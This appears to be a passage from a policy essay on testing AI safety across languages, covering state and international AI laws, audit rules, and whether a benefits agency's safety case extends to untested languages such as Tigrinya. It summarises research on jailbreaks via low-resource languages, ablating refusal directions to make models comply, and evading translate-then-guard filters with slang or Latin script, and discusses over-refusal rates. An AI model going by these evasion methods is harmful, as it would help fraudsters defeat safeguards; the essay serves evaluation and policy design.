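| California SB 53 | List of supported languages | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | List of supported languages | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | List of supported languages | In force from 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
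| California SB 813 | None | Criteria for verification organisations due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | None | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Government Operations Agency, with referral to the Attorney General |

The penalties for large developers are modest. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for them, but it has no civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that leaves out the list. Illinois can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

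New York could add more detailed requirements without passing a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking power under the act as broad. The department might require developers to report which languages they used to test weapons-related safeguards. Developers could object that the legislature amended the act to align it with California's, which does not require such reporting.

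### What the new audit laws could reach

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins describe it as an annual compliance audit. The auditor could check whether a developer had kept a promise in its published safety framework to test weapons safeguards in 30 languages, but would have little basis for objecting to English-only tests if the framework promised only "rigorous testing". The law may therefore reward developers for making vague promises.

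California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require anyone to be audited. If a developer or deployer is sued over harm caused by its AI, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

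Applicants for designation must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the state agency must consider whether their staff have enough technical expertise. The agency could ask how they would validate an LLM judge in Vietnamese, or whether any of their staff read Vietnamese. It will consult working groups, so people who want the criteria to cover languages can argue for this before 2028.

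AB 1405 regulates auditors who check AI systems' internal controls for compliance with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor's report to disclose anything within the agreed scope that the auditor did not assess. If the scope covered an assistant's safeguards in 24 languages and the auditor tested only five, the report would have to disclose that the other 19 were not assessed. The audit team must also collectively have any specialised expertise the subject requires, which for an audit of Tigrinya replies should include the ability to read Tigrinya.

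An auditor could avoid the disclosure by agreeing a narrower scope with the client. If the scope were "safeguards in English", Tigrinya would fall outside it and wouldn't count as an unassessed matter. The auditor also owes the report to the company it audits, not the public, so a Tigrinya speaker might never learn what the report left out. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few such standards exist for safety tests in many languages.

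### Rules and guidance in Asia

China sets numerical pass marks. Under its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, providers must draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of them. On another 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%. These measures are similar to the harmless response and over-refusal rates. A model that just met the 95% mark on 300 questions could still have a true failure rate of about 7.6%.

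The same document's rules on training data call for several sources in each language, but it sets no quota of languages for the test questions. A provider could presumably pass with questions only in Mandarin and offer the service in Uyghur. China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration enforces with other authorities, forbid ethnic discrimination. A service that refused honest questions in Uyghur far more often than in Mandarin might violate that rule, but unequal performance isn't necessarily discrimination, and the rule doesn't specify how to test for it.

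Neither South Korea's AI Basic Act nor Japan's AI Promotion Act requires separate tests for each language. The Korean act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, requires notices to users of generative AI, safety measures for the most computationally demanding models, and risk management for "high-impact" uses. The Ministry of Science and ICT can impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but it announced a grace period of at least a year. The Japanese act, fully in force since September 2025, relies on government guidance and investigations and has no fines.

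Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) is voluntary. It encourages governments to work with local communities on training data that represent their languages and settings. Such data could improve a model but would not show whether it is safe. Singapore has done more for multilingual testing through the joint exercises it led than through this framework.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are also voluntary, but its data protection law has a binding language rule. Companies that ask for consent to use personal data must let people read the request in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution. A company could therefore have to offer a consent notice in Santali for a chatbot that nobody has tested in Santali. Legislators can check a translated notice more easily than a model's behaviour, which may be why rules about notices are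 more common.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at a summit hosted by India. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognised the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The commitments go further than most of the laws above because they cover testing and focus on the languages developers are most likely to neglect.

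The commitments are voluntary, so a signatory that built no such evaluation would risk its reputation but not a fine. Consumer protection law might apply if a company falsely claimed to have tested its model in Santali, but a statement that only recognises a need is much vaguer, and a regulator would struggle to prove it false. A government could make the promise enforceable by writing it into a purchasing contract that names the languages and sets a deadline.

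### Technical standards

The main technical standards are too general to supply much of the detail that the laws leave out. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define how, and by what criteria, it will verify an AI system, and to assess the system's effects on people. An auditor could reasonably expect a benefits agency's assessment to consider claimants who don't speak the national language. But the organisation chooses its own test criteria and the scope of its management system, and the standard doesn't specify languages or a sample size.

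ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems, defines robustness as keeping a system's level of functional correctness "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this would include a change from English to Tigrinya, along with every other change in circumstances. Auditors would therefore need a more precise test specification before they could certify a system against it.

### Reporting by language under the Digital Services Act

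The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish reports on their content moderation every six months. Under Article 42, these reports must break down the company's human moderators and indicators of the accuracy of its automated moderation by official EU language. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

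The Commission has already found the staffing figures useful. In May 2024, it asked X for information about its moderation after the company's reports showed that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% in about five months. The number of EU languages the team covered had fallen from 11 to seven. A staffing total for all languages would not have shown that drop in coverage.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the act doesn't define the indicator. Meta, for example, has reported how often it reversed automated removals. Suppose a platform's filter removes 100 posts in German and 100 in Maltese, and the platform later restores five in each. This measure would give an error rate of 5% for both languages, even if the filter had missed 50 harmful posts in German and 900 in Maltese. The filter could also look unusually accurate in a language whose users rarely appeal.

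Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their data in a common format, which makes reports easier to compare, but the reports still omit harmful posts that nobody counted. A similar law for AI models would need to name the measures, such as the harmless response and over-refusal rates. For each language, it would also need to require a check of the grader and reporting of the number of prompts.

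The choice of languages would matter just as much. The EU's 24 official languages differ from the 24 on the benefits agency's menu. The official list includes Maltese but not Arabic, Somali or Tigrinya, however many people in the EU speak them. A duty limited to official languages would leave out some of the claimants for whom the agency most needs evidence.

### Proposals for a European reporting duty

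*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024), written before the Code of Practice existed, recommended requiring developers of models with systemic risk to report how capable those models are in the EU's 24 official languages and how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks in all natural languages. The difference in coverage makes sense because most EU residents use an official language, whereas an attacker can choose any language.

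Kanepajs and colleagues wanted the EU's AI Office to enforce the duty. They also called for independent tests by outside auditors with access to more than a model's replies, citizens' juries to discuss which abilities the public values, and public funding for datasets in low-resource languages.

They argued against initially setting pass marks because there was no agreed test to attach them to. Published results would let buyers compare models and push developers to improve, and the EU could introduce minimum levels once the tests had matured. They pointed to emissions rules, where disclosure came first and stricter limits later.

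In a test supporting the proposal, five models each received 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each official language. Google Translate produced the non-English prompts, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies. A regression found that GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted more harmful requests in languages with less text on the web. If the regression used natural logarithms, the odds of a harmful request succeeding in a language with a tenth as much web text were about 41% higher for GPT-4o and 55% higher for Mistral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant relationship, and none of the five models refused significantly more harmless requests in languages with less web text.

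The experiment cost about $135 in model fees, so a basic reporting duty would cost a frontier developer very little. But that figure didn't cover native speakers. The researchers examined the 19 "harmful" prompts that models had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless. The sample is also small for a safety claim. A model that refused all 100 harmful prompts in a language could still have a true failure rate of 3%, or 6% after correcting for testing 24 languages.

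Kanepajs and colleagues also suggested that failing to ensure basic safety in all languages could lead to violations of Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. Article 22 of the Charter requires respect for linguistic diversity.

The argument is stronger against a public agency than against a developer, because the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but does not directly bind private companies. An agency that knowingly gave Tigrinya speakers a less reliable assistant while applying EU law would be open to challenge. It could reply that it had no duty to offer Tigrinya and that its French assistant was open to everyone. That defence would be weaker if the agency had offered Tigrinya as an option and a claimant had lost money by relying on the assistant's answer.

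Little of the reporting proposal has become law. The Code of Practice doesn't require capability results in the 24 official languages or jailbreak results in all languages. The American lists of supported languages are mandatory and public but contain no results. The New Delhi commitments do concern evaluations, but they are voluntary. This matters for the step-by-step strategy because a regulator would need several years of comparable results, not just lists of languages, before it could set a pass mark.

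The demand for jailbreak reports in all natural languages also has a practical problem. Kanepajs and colleagues partly acknowledge it, noting that people can mix the world's 7,000 languages into perhaps millions of hybrids, which could make it infeasible to test them all with prompts. A workable law would have to name a set of languages to test, require a sample of the others, and let the regulator change the sample without warning so that developers couldn't prepare only for the listed languages.

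## Whether a safety case can cover untested languages

Suppose the agency has run its fraud test in seven of its 24 languages, including English, Spanish and Arabic, and the assistant has passed in all seven. The minister's promise also covers Somali, Tigrinya and the other 15 languages on the menu, and many people will assume it covers Oromo. The agency must test those languages too, find a good reason to believe the seven results apply to them, or promise less.

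### The step from tested to served languages

The agency's safety case would have these parts:

- Claim: in every served language, the assistant responds harmlessly to at least 98% of fraud requests.
- Evidence: the assistant passed the fraud test in seven languages.
- Argument: what is true in the seven tested languages is also true in the other served languages.

The claim could be false even if the evidence were perfect, because the assistant could help with half of the fraud requests in Tigrinya without contradicting any of the seven results. Clymer and colleagues call the general problem "distribution shift", meaning that a system is used in different conditions from those in which evaluators tested it. They recommend that regulators review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe. Here, whoever writes the risk case would look for a served language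 in which the safety argument fails.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the owner of an AI application often can't control updates to the model behind it. The developer could therefore change the agency's model without notice, and the argument might then no longer hold.

### A shared refusal mechanism

If the assistant refuses through the same internal mechanism in every language, the agency could argue that it has tested this mechanism seven times and that the result applies wherever the mechanism operates. Researchers can check part of this argument in models whose internal workings they can inspect.

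As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and took the difference:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

They then gave the models new harmful requests in 14 languages, removed the part of the activations that lay along this direction, and counted how often the models complied. Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance in the other languages too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or higher. This is good evidence that the models refuse in much the same way in every language where they refuse reliably.

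A model can refuse harmful requests much less often in one language than in another. Before any interference with the models, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 56.6% in Yoruba, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% and 82.9%. Wang and colleagues think this happens because models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. Their measure of separation fits this explanation only loosely. Llama's separation score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

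*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured how far each prompt moved a model along a direction learned from ten high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts usually moved the model further than harmless ones, but not as far as harmful prompts did in high-resource languages, so they reached the range associated with refusal less often. Artificially shifting the model further along this direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed a larger shift, and the model still failed to refuse some harmful prompts.

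If many prompts lie close to the point where a model starts to refuse, its behaviour should also be less consistent. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt ten times and found that models switched between safe and unsafe replies more often in low-resource languages. A fraudster can exploit this by sending the same request again.

### How far the mechanism extends

The experiment by Wang and colleagues included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. Ivanova (2026) repeated it in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction.

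| Language | Unmodified model | With the English direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English. Applying the English refusal direction had some effect in every language, but the model still complied with more than two in five harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions learned from those two languages were of little use. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at about 6%, and in Bashkir it lowered compliance instead of raising it. Ivanova concludes that the universality of refusal directions is a matter of degree.

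The translations are a weakness of this experiment. Google's software produced them, and Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages tested, checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Some of the Bashkir prompts may no longer have asked for anything harmful.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used prompts that native speakers had corrected in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English refusal direction was present in each language's own difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

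retained share = (English direction · other language's direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot product multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds the results. A language that contained the whole English direction would score 100%, and an unrelated one would score 0%. At a middle layer of three models, nearly every language scored below 10%, and several scores were negative. Swahili scored 27% in Llama but −7% in Mistral.

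Oppong and colleagues analysed activations instead of replies, so their percentages don't measure how much of the signal a model needs to refuse. They also wrote a second version of each prompt with local expressions and settings. The two versions produced almost the same direction within each language, which suggests that unfamiliar cultural references weren't the main reason for the weak signal.

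These results are hard to reconcile with *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which found a usable signal in Amharic and Swahili using different prompts and layers. The choice of layer may partly explain the discrepancy. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, but the two were most similar several layers later. An auditor who examined only one layer could wrongly conclude that a model had no shared mechanism.

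According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), refusal is largely independent of language in some model architectures, but not in those where the internal features for harmless requests depend heavily on the language. A finding about Gemma or Llama is therefore weak evidence about the model the agency rents. The developer would have to examine that model, and even if its refusal proved largely independent of language, the failure rate in Tigrinya would still be unknown.

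### Safety training in one language

A developer might argue that safety training in English improves behaviour in all languages, even if the internal mechanism isn't identical. *One Anchor for All* (2026) uses English examples to adjust only the neurons (small computing units inside the model) involved in safety across languages. It reports that this consistently improved safety in models that process images as well as text, including in languages absent from the training. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) similarly looks for safety neurons that another language shares with English, then trains the model to use more of the English safety neurons for requests in that language.

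An improvement can still leave a large gap. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama 3.1 models whose refusals somebody had already disabled. They retrained them on pairs of replies, so that the models learned to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Each test had 1,400 harmful requests per language. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gave these shares of harmful replies:

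| Training languages | English | Czech | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals disabled) | 81.1% | 70.1% | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| English only | under 0.1% | 3.2% | 13.5% | 19.8% |
| Six high-resource languages | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 11.1% |
| All 12 languages in the study | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training in English cut harmful replies in Slovenian by nearly three quarters, but the remaining rate was about ten times the 2% that the agency's promise allows. In French and Spanish, the same model gave harmful replies less than 0.4% of the time. A tester who checked only English, French and Spanish would have seen no sign of the problem in Slovenian.

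Training in all 12 languages used 12 times as many examples as training in English alone, so some of its benefit may have come from the extra examples. A model with its refusals removed may also learn differently from a normal one.

The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, didn't have the same gap. After English-only training, it gave harmful replies to 0.9% of requests in English and 2.1% in Slovenian. But the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in Slovenian, Slovak, Czech and German. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language. A developer therefore can't assume that a transfer result from a small model will hold for a larger one, or that a low failure rate means the model works properly in that language.

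The agency could learn more from a list of the languages in the developer's safety training than from a general statement that safety carries over to other languages. If the list included Somali, the agency would have reason to expect a better result in Somali, but it would still need the test.

### What English interpretability evidence adds

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings as well as its replies. A developer might use English prompts to show that its model internally separates harmful requests from harmless ones with great accuracy. Oppong and colleagues found this in all the models they examined, but the detectors they trained on English activations performed unevenly in the African languages. Good internal evidence in English therefore doesn't rule out failure in Hausa.

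Failing a safety test in English is stronger evidence about other languages than passing one. Removing the English refusal direction disabled refusals in many languages. If a developer fine-tuned the agency's model and damaged this mechanism in English, the agency should expect damage in French and Arabic too, and repeat all its tests.

The method could also help an auditor decide where to test. Someone with access to the model could run a few dozen Tigrinya fraud prompts through it and measure how far they move it along the English direction. A weak response would be a reason to test Tigrinya early. This step would require good Tigrinya prompts but no grading of replies. The agency probably couldn't do this itself, because customers who rent a model usually see only its replies.

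### Inability in the strongest language

In what Clymer and colleagues call an "inability argument", a developer argues that a system couldn't cause a given harm in any realistic setting. Testers work out how someone might use the system to cause the harm, design tasks that any such plan would require, and train the system to perform them. If the system still fails, and the testers are about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability.

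This argument extends to other languages. If a model can't explain how to make a particular weapon in its strongest language, even with its refusals removed, asking in a language it handles worse shouldn't help. English is often the strongest language for general knowledge. In the tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the ordinary version of the larger Llama model answered 81% of exam-style questions correctly in English and 62% in Lithuanian. The smaller one scored 66% and 42%.

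But these are averages, and a model that does better in English overall can still give particular facts only when asked in another language. It might have learned a laboratory technique from Russian manuals and fail to retrieve it when someone asks in English. An attacker building a weapon may need only one missing step, so testers should also ask in languages that have a substantial technical literature on the subject.

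Testers can't always reveal an ability by removing a model's refusals and asking it questions. Clymer and colleagues consider the best current method to be supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the task done well. They caution that if the model still fails, this is mainly evidence that it can't do the task with the strategies in those examples. Examples written only in English may not bring out a technique that the model learned in Russian.

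The argument also fails when language is part of the harm. For example, a model's ability to write convincing scam messages for Somali speakers depends on how well it writes Somali, so its best possible performance in English is neither an upper limit on that ability nor a good estimate of it.

The agency can't use an inability argument to show that the assistant won't forge payslips, because any capable model can write a payslip. It could use one for the narrower promise that the assistant can't reveal which claims the agency's inspectors select for checks. If the selection rules are secret and nobody has given them to the model, it can't disclose them in any language. The agency would need to search everything it has connected to the assistant, including documents in Somali and Tigrinya, because a leaflet for community groups might describe a rule that the English pages leave out.

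### Seven passes out of seven

Opinion pollsters learn about millions of voters from a small random sample, and the agency might hope to do the same with languages. Suppose it draws seven languages by lot from a large set of served languages, and the assistant passes in all seven. If a share q of the languages would fail, the chance of seven passes is (1 − q)⁷. The largest q that remains plausible at the 95% level is:

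(1 − q)⁷ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%

After passing all seven tests, the assistant could therefore still fail in about a third of the languages. The calculation also assumes that every pass is correct, although each test has a margin of error.

The numbers are slightly better for a fixed menu of 24 languages, because every tested language is one fewer to worry about. If k of the 24 would fail, the chance that n languages drawn by lot all pass is:

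C(24 − k, n) / C(24, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If seven languages on the menu were failing, seven random tests would miss all of them 5.6% of the time, so the agency couldn't rule out seven failing languages.

| Languages drawn by lot, all of which pass | Failing languages on the menu that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 7 | up to 7 |
| 12 | up to 3 |
| 19 | up to 1 |
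| 23 | 0 |

Sampling saves almost no testing when a safety case makes a claim about every language. If exactly one of the 24 languages fails, testing 19 of them at random has a 5 in 24 chance of missing it. The agency has to test 23 to bring that chance below 5%, so it might as well test all 24.

Sampling can support a weaker claim. If a system passed in all 29 languages drawn at random from a large set, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it would pass in at least 90% of the set. A buyer could use this to compare developers. But it would not assure a claimant that the system works in their language, and a fraudster could search for a language in which it fails.

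Developers also don't choose their test languages at random. Six of the seven languages in Anthropic's tests of harmful requests (all but Hindi) were also in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. In those six, Gemma 2 9B complied with at most 7.9% of harmful requests, compared with 56.6% in Yoruba. A tester could add several more languages from that experiment, such as German, Spanish, Polish and Thai, without finding a rate above 7.9%. The number of languages in a test therefore matters less than whether a language like Yoruba had a chance of being chosen.

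### Predicting the result in an untested language

The agency could predict how the assistant will behave in each language instead of treating languages as interchangeable, perhaps using the amount of text available, the script, related languages and the assistant's scores on ordinary comprehension questions. If it predicted a 0.5% failure rate for Tigrinya, and similar predictions had rarely been wrong by more than one percentage point, the agency could argue that Tigrinya meets the 2% limit.

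Resource level predicts the broad pattern in some models, but not reliably for individual languages. Japanese has a larger share of web text than Thai or Arabic, but in tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, 10.0% in Thai and 6.1% in Arabic. For the models that Zhang and colleagues found least safe in English, resource level would predict the opposite of the observed pattern.

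The number of speakers is no better as a predictor. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian (8.4 million against 5.1 million), but the model in Ivanova's experiment complied far more often in Tajik. Results can differ even between closely related languages. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, yet after English-only training, the larger Llama model gave harmful replies to 3.2% of requests in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak.

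The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues built ranks replies in a language it has no data for better than these simple comparisons do, but the agency needs a failure rate. Even with data from every language, the model's predicted chance of a safe reply typically differed from the observed rate by about 14 percentage points for a given combination of model, prompt and language. Some of these errors cancel out when an auditor averages over many prompts, but an error about the overall difficulty of Tigrinya would not, because it shifts the predictions for every Tigrinya prompt in the same direction.

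The agency can check its own predictions by leaving out each tested language in turn, predicting its failure rate from the others, and recording by how much the true rate exceeds the prediction. Suppose it does this for m languages. If an untested language is no different in kind from the tested ones, the chance that its error is larger than all the recorded errors is:

1 / (m + 1)

With seven tested languages, the chance that a single untested language has a larger error than any recorded is 12.5%, and the agency would need to test 19 languages to bring it down to 5%. With seven tested languages and 17 untested ones, the chance that at least one of the 17 has a larger error than any recorded is 17/24, or 71%.

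The assumption that untested languages resemble tested ones is also doubtful, because agencies tend to test languages for which they can find readers and data. Tigrinya may be untested because the agency found few readers and little data. The agency can use predictions to decide what to test next, but it shouldn't clear a language based on a prediction alone.

### Safeguards that don't depend on language

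A developer might concede that the model behaves differently across languages but argue that a safeguard around it works the same way in all of them. The most common proposal is to translate every message into English and pass the translation to a guard model. The developer would then need to certify only the English guard. Clymer and colleagues would class this as a control argument, which is an argument that measures around a system prevent harm it could otherwise do.

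The translator is now the part that depends on language. Suppose it preserves the meaning of 90% of fraudulent Tigrinya requests, and the guard catches 99% of those. Together they catch about 89% of the fraudulent requests. The system is most vulnerable when the assistant interprets a message more accurately than the translator does. A fraudster could look for such messages by trying slang or Tigrinya written in Latin letters.

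A different design closes this gap by giving the model only the English translation and translating its English reply back for the user. If the translation omits the request to forge a payslip, the model never receives it. Because every request reaches the model in English, the English fraud test is much stronger evidence. The agency should still include translated messages in that test, because a clumsy translation from Somali may read differently from what an English speaker would type.

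Krasnodębska and colleagues tried such a design with EuroLLM-9B as the translator. In low-resource languages, the smaller Llama models wrote more fluent and correct replies this way than when they answered directly, but the larger model gained little. The scores measured the quality of replies to harmless requests, such as writing a polite message, and did not cover refusals. In a benefits service, the design could also create new mistakes. If the translator confuses "gross income" with "net income", a correct English answer becomes wrong advice in Tigrinya.

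Another safeguard classifies requests using the model's activations instead of a translation. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes a system whose detector was trained mainly on high-resource languages. The system strengthened the model's refusal direction when the detector classified a request as harmful and removed it when the detector classified the request as harmless. In six low-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones rose from about 34 points to 54.5. The model therefore still failed to refuse many harmful requests or refused many harmless ones.

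That result relied on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language to set the detector's threshold. A threshold from high-resource languages also improved results for Qwen and Gemma, while Llama benefited from examples in the target language. Writing a few dozen labelled prompts takes far less work than running a full test, but someone still has to do it for each untested language, such as Tigrinya.

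Some safeguards don't depend on language. For example, the agency could compare every payslip with the employer's tax records before paying a claim, which would catch a forgery whether the fraudster had asked for help in English or Oromo. This check would support the claim that forged payslips rarely lead to payments, but it wouldn't make the minister's sentence true or protect a landlord who receives the same forgery. Still, if the agency mainly wants to avoid losing public money, the check may help more than any improvement in refusals.

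### Claiming less

The agency can limit its claim to the seven tested languages. The evidence then supports the claim directly, and the agency doesn't need a theory about what languages have in common to extend the results to untested ones.

A safety case for the seven languages has to justify the assumption that people will use the assistant only in those languages. In the framework of Clymer and colleagues, developers have to defend their claims about the deployment setting, such as the claim that companies will follow the terms of service. A menu listing only the seven languages doesn't ensure that people will keep to them, because the assistant may still answer a message written in Oromo.

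How much it matters that a safety case leaves out untested languages depends on the property it covers. If the property is accuracy, a clear notice in Tigrinya that nobody has checked the answers lets a claimant decide whether to call an interpreter instead. If the property is refusal of harmful requests, a notice won't stop a fraudster and may even help one. Limiting the claim to tested languages then makes the certificate accurate but doesn't reduce the risk, unless the agency also stops the assistant from answering in other languages.

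Stopping those answers would also harm some users. A Tigrinya speaker who can't read the agency's other languages would lose the service, and a slightly unreliable assistant might have been better for her than a long wait for an interpreter. The agency would have to weigh this against the harm of wrong answers, which it can't estimate without some testing in Tigrinya.

### Different properties need different arguments

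An argument that works for refusals may not work for accuracy. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger Llama model in all 12 languages, its rate of harmful replies was 0% in English and 0.3% in Lithuanian. But its scores on exam-style questions barely changed, leaving it at 81% in English and 61% in Lithuanian.

The table gives the most that each argument can support for an untested language.

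| Argument | Hazardous capability | Refusal | Accuracy and honesty | Expressed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism or training | Little | A reason to expect some transfer | Little | Little |
| Inability in the strongest language | Strong support, if testers also check other likely languages | None | None | None |
| Random sample of languages | A limit on the share of languages that fail | The same | The same | The same, if the agency defines a pass |
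| Prediction | Where to test next | Where to test next | A rough estimate | Where to test next |
| Translation into English for the model | Little | Good support, if the English test includes translated messages | Some, but translation adds errors | Some, but translation can change the tone |

Refusals and exam scores are not enough to show that a model is honest. A model may know the income limit in Somali and still fail to admit that its previous answer was wrong. Anthropic found Claude most candid about its own errors in Dutch, so candour in English is not a reliable guide to candour in other languages. The agency could test each language by giving the assistant a conversation in which it has already made a mistake and asking it to check its answer.

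Anthropic measured differences in warmth and rigour between languages, so a safety case can't claim that a model expresses the same values in all of them. The agency could make a smaller claim, such as that the assistant always points out a missing medical certificate. Translating every appeal into English might help, because the model would then read both the Hindi and the Russian appeal in the same language. But the translation back into Hindi could soften the warning. If "your appeal will fail without this" became "you may wish to add this", the Hindi speaker might still send her appeal without the certificate.

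## What regulators and deployers should require

The agency now has a full fraud test in seven languages and very little evidence on the other 17 it offers. A regulator could require the same test in all 24, require more testing where failures would do more harm, or require the agency only to publish what it has tested.

### How much testing to demand

The argument for an equal standard is that a claimant can't see how much evidence supports an answer, so a promise should mean the same in every language. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) apply this idea to systems that sort messages automatically. They want the same limit on errors in every language, with people handling whatever the system can't sort reliably. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that the safety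 claims of any system marketed as multilingual should hold across all its languages, but they would test only 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each of six levels of available data.

No programme can test 7,000 languages in full, so the Frontier Model Forum prefers to use its coverage tiers to match the depth of testing to the risk. But evaluators then have to judge the risk before they test. The amount of data in a language is a poor guide to that risk, since Zhang and colleagues found that some models were least safe in English.

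Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange wanted the EU to start with published results and add pass marks once the tests had matured. Several American states ask only for a list of supported languages. Published results would help a housing agency choose between developers. They would help a Tigrinya speaker less, because she can't take her claim for housing support to a competing agency.

### Counting both errors

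In a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lucas and colleagues describe a "dual curse", in which speakers of low-resource languages get more harmful output and less useful help. In their example, a model writes ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refuses to write in English, but won't tell a Javanese-speaking student about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66.

They want developers to publish two rates for each language and place:

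- The attack success rate is the chance that a model produces forbidden content when somebody tries to make it do so.
- The false refusal rate is the chance that it refuses a request that the affected community considers legitimate.

Fluent speakers would check both. Lucas and colleagues also want developers to publish the gap between English and every other language, and the largest gap overall.

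*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that if a developer reports only the false alarm rate, the language a moderation system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A filter that can interpret very little of a language may flag almost nothing in it, so it rarely blocks honest messages but also rarely stops harmful ones.

The evidence for the dual curse is older than it looks. Lucas and colleagues attribute the Javanese failures to GPT-5, but the study they cite dates from 2024, before GPT-5 existed, and they later attribute the same behaviour to GPT-4. Their main figure, a rise in harmful replies from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, also comes from tests of GPT-4. They call for independent replication. The case for reporting both rates doesn't depend on these figures, because a developer can always improve one rate by making the other worse.

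### Letting affected communities define harm

Lucas and colleagues also want affected communities to help specify what counts as harm. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that they often miss linguistic variation and culturally specific harm. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an experiment published by Mozilla.ai, gives the example of advising a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy, which could expose them to persecution. The benefits assistant might give this advice to a Tigrinya-speaking refugee who needs a birth certificate to claim child allowance, and a tester who had never fled a government would probably mark it as helpful.

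But members of a community disagree, and the people who speak for it may not represent everyone. If elders from an Arabic-speaking community decided which questions were legitimate, they might exclude a gay claimant's question about claiming with his partner. Lucas and colleagues partly address this by keeping universal rules for the gravest harms and counting over-broad restrictions as false refusals. For a public service, the law is a firmer safeguard, so communities can add harms and honest questions to the test but shouldn't be able to remove questions that claimants are entitled to ask.

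Contributors should also control what happens to their work. Lucas and colleagues suggest letting a community permit research on its language data while forbidding commercial use. The agency's Tigrinya interpreters might agree to write test prompts for the agency but not want the developer to train on those prompts.

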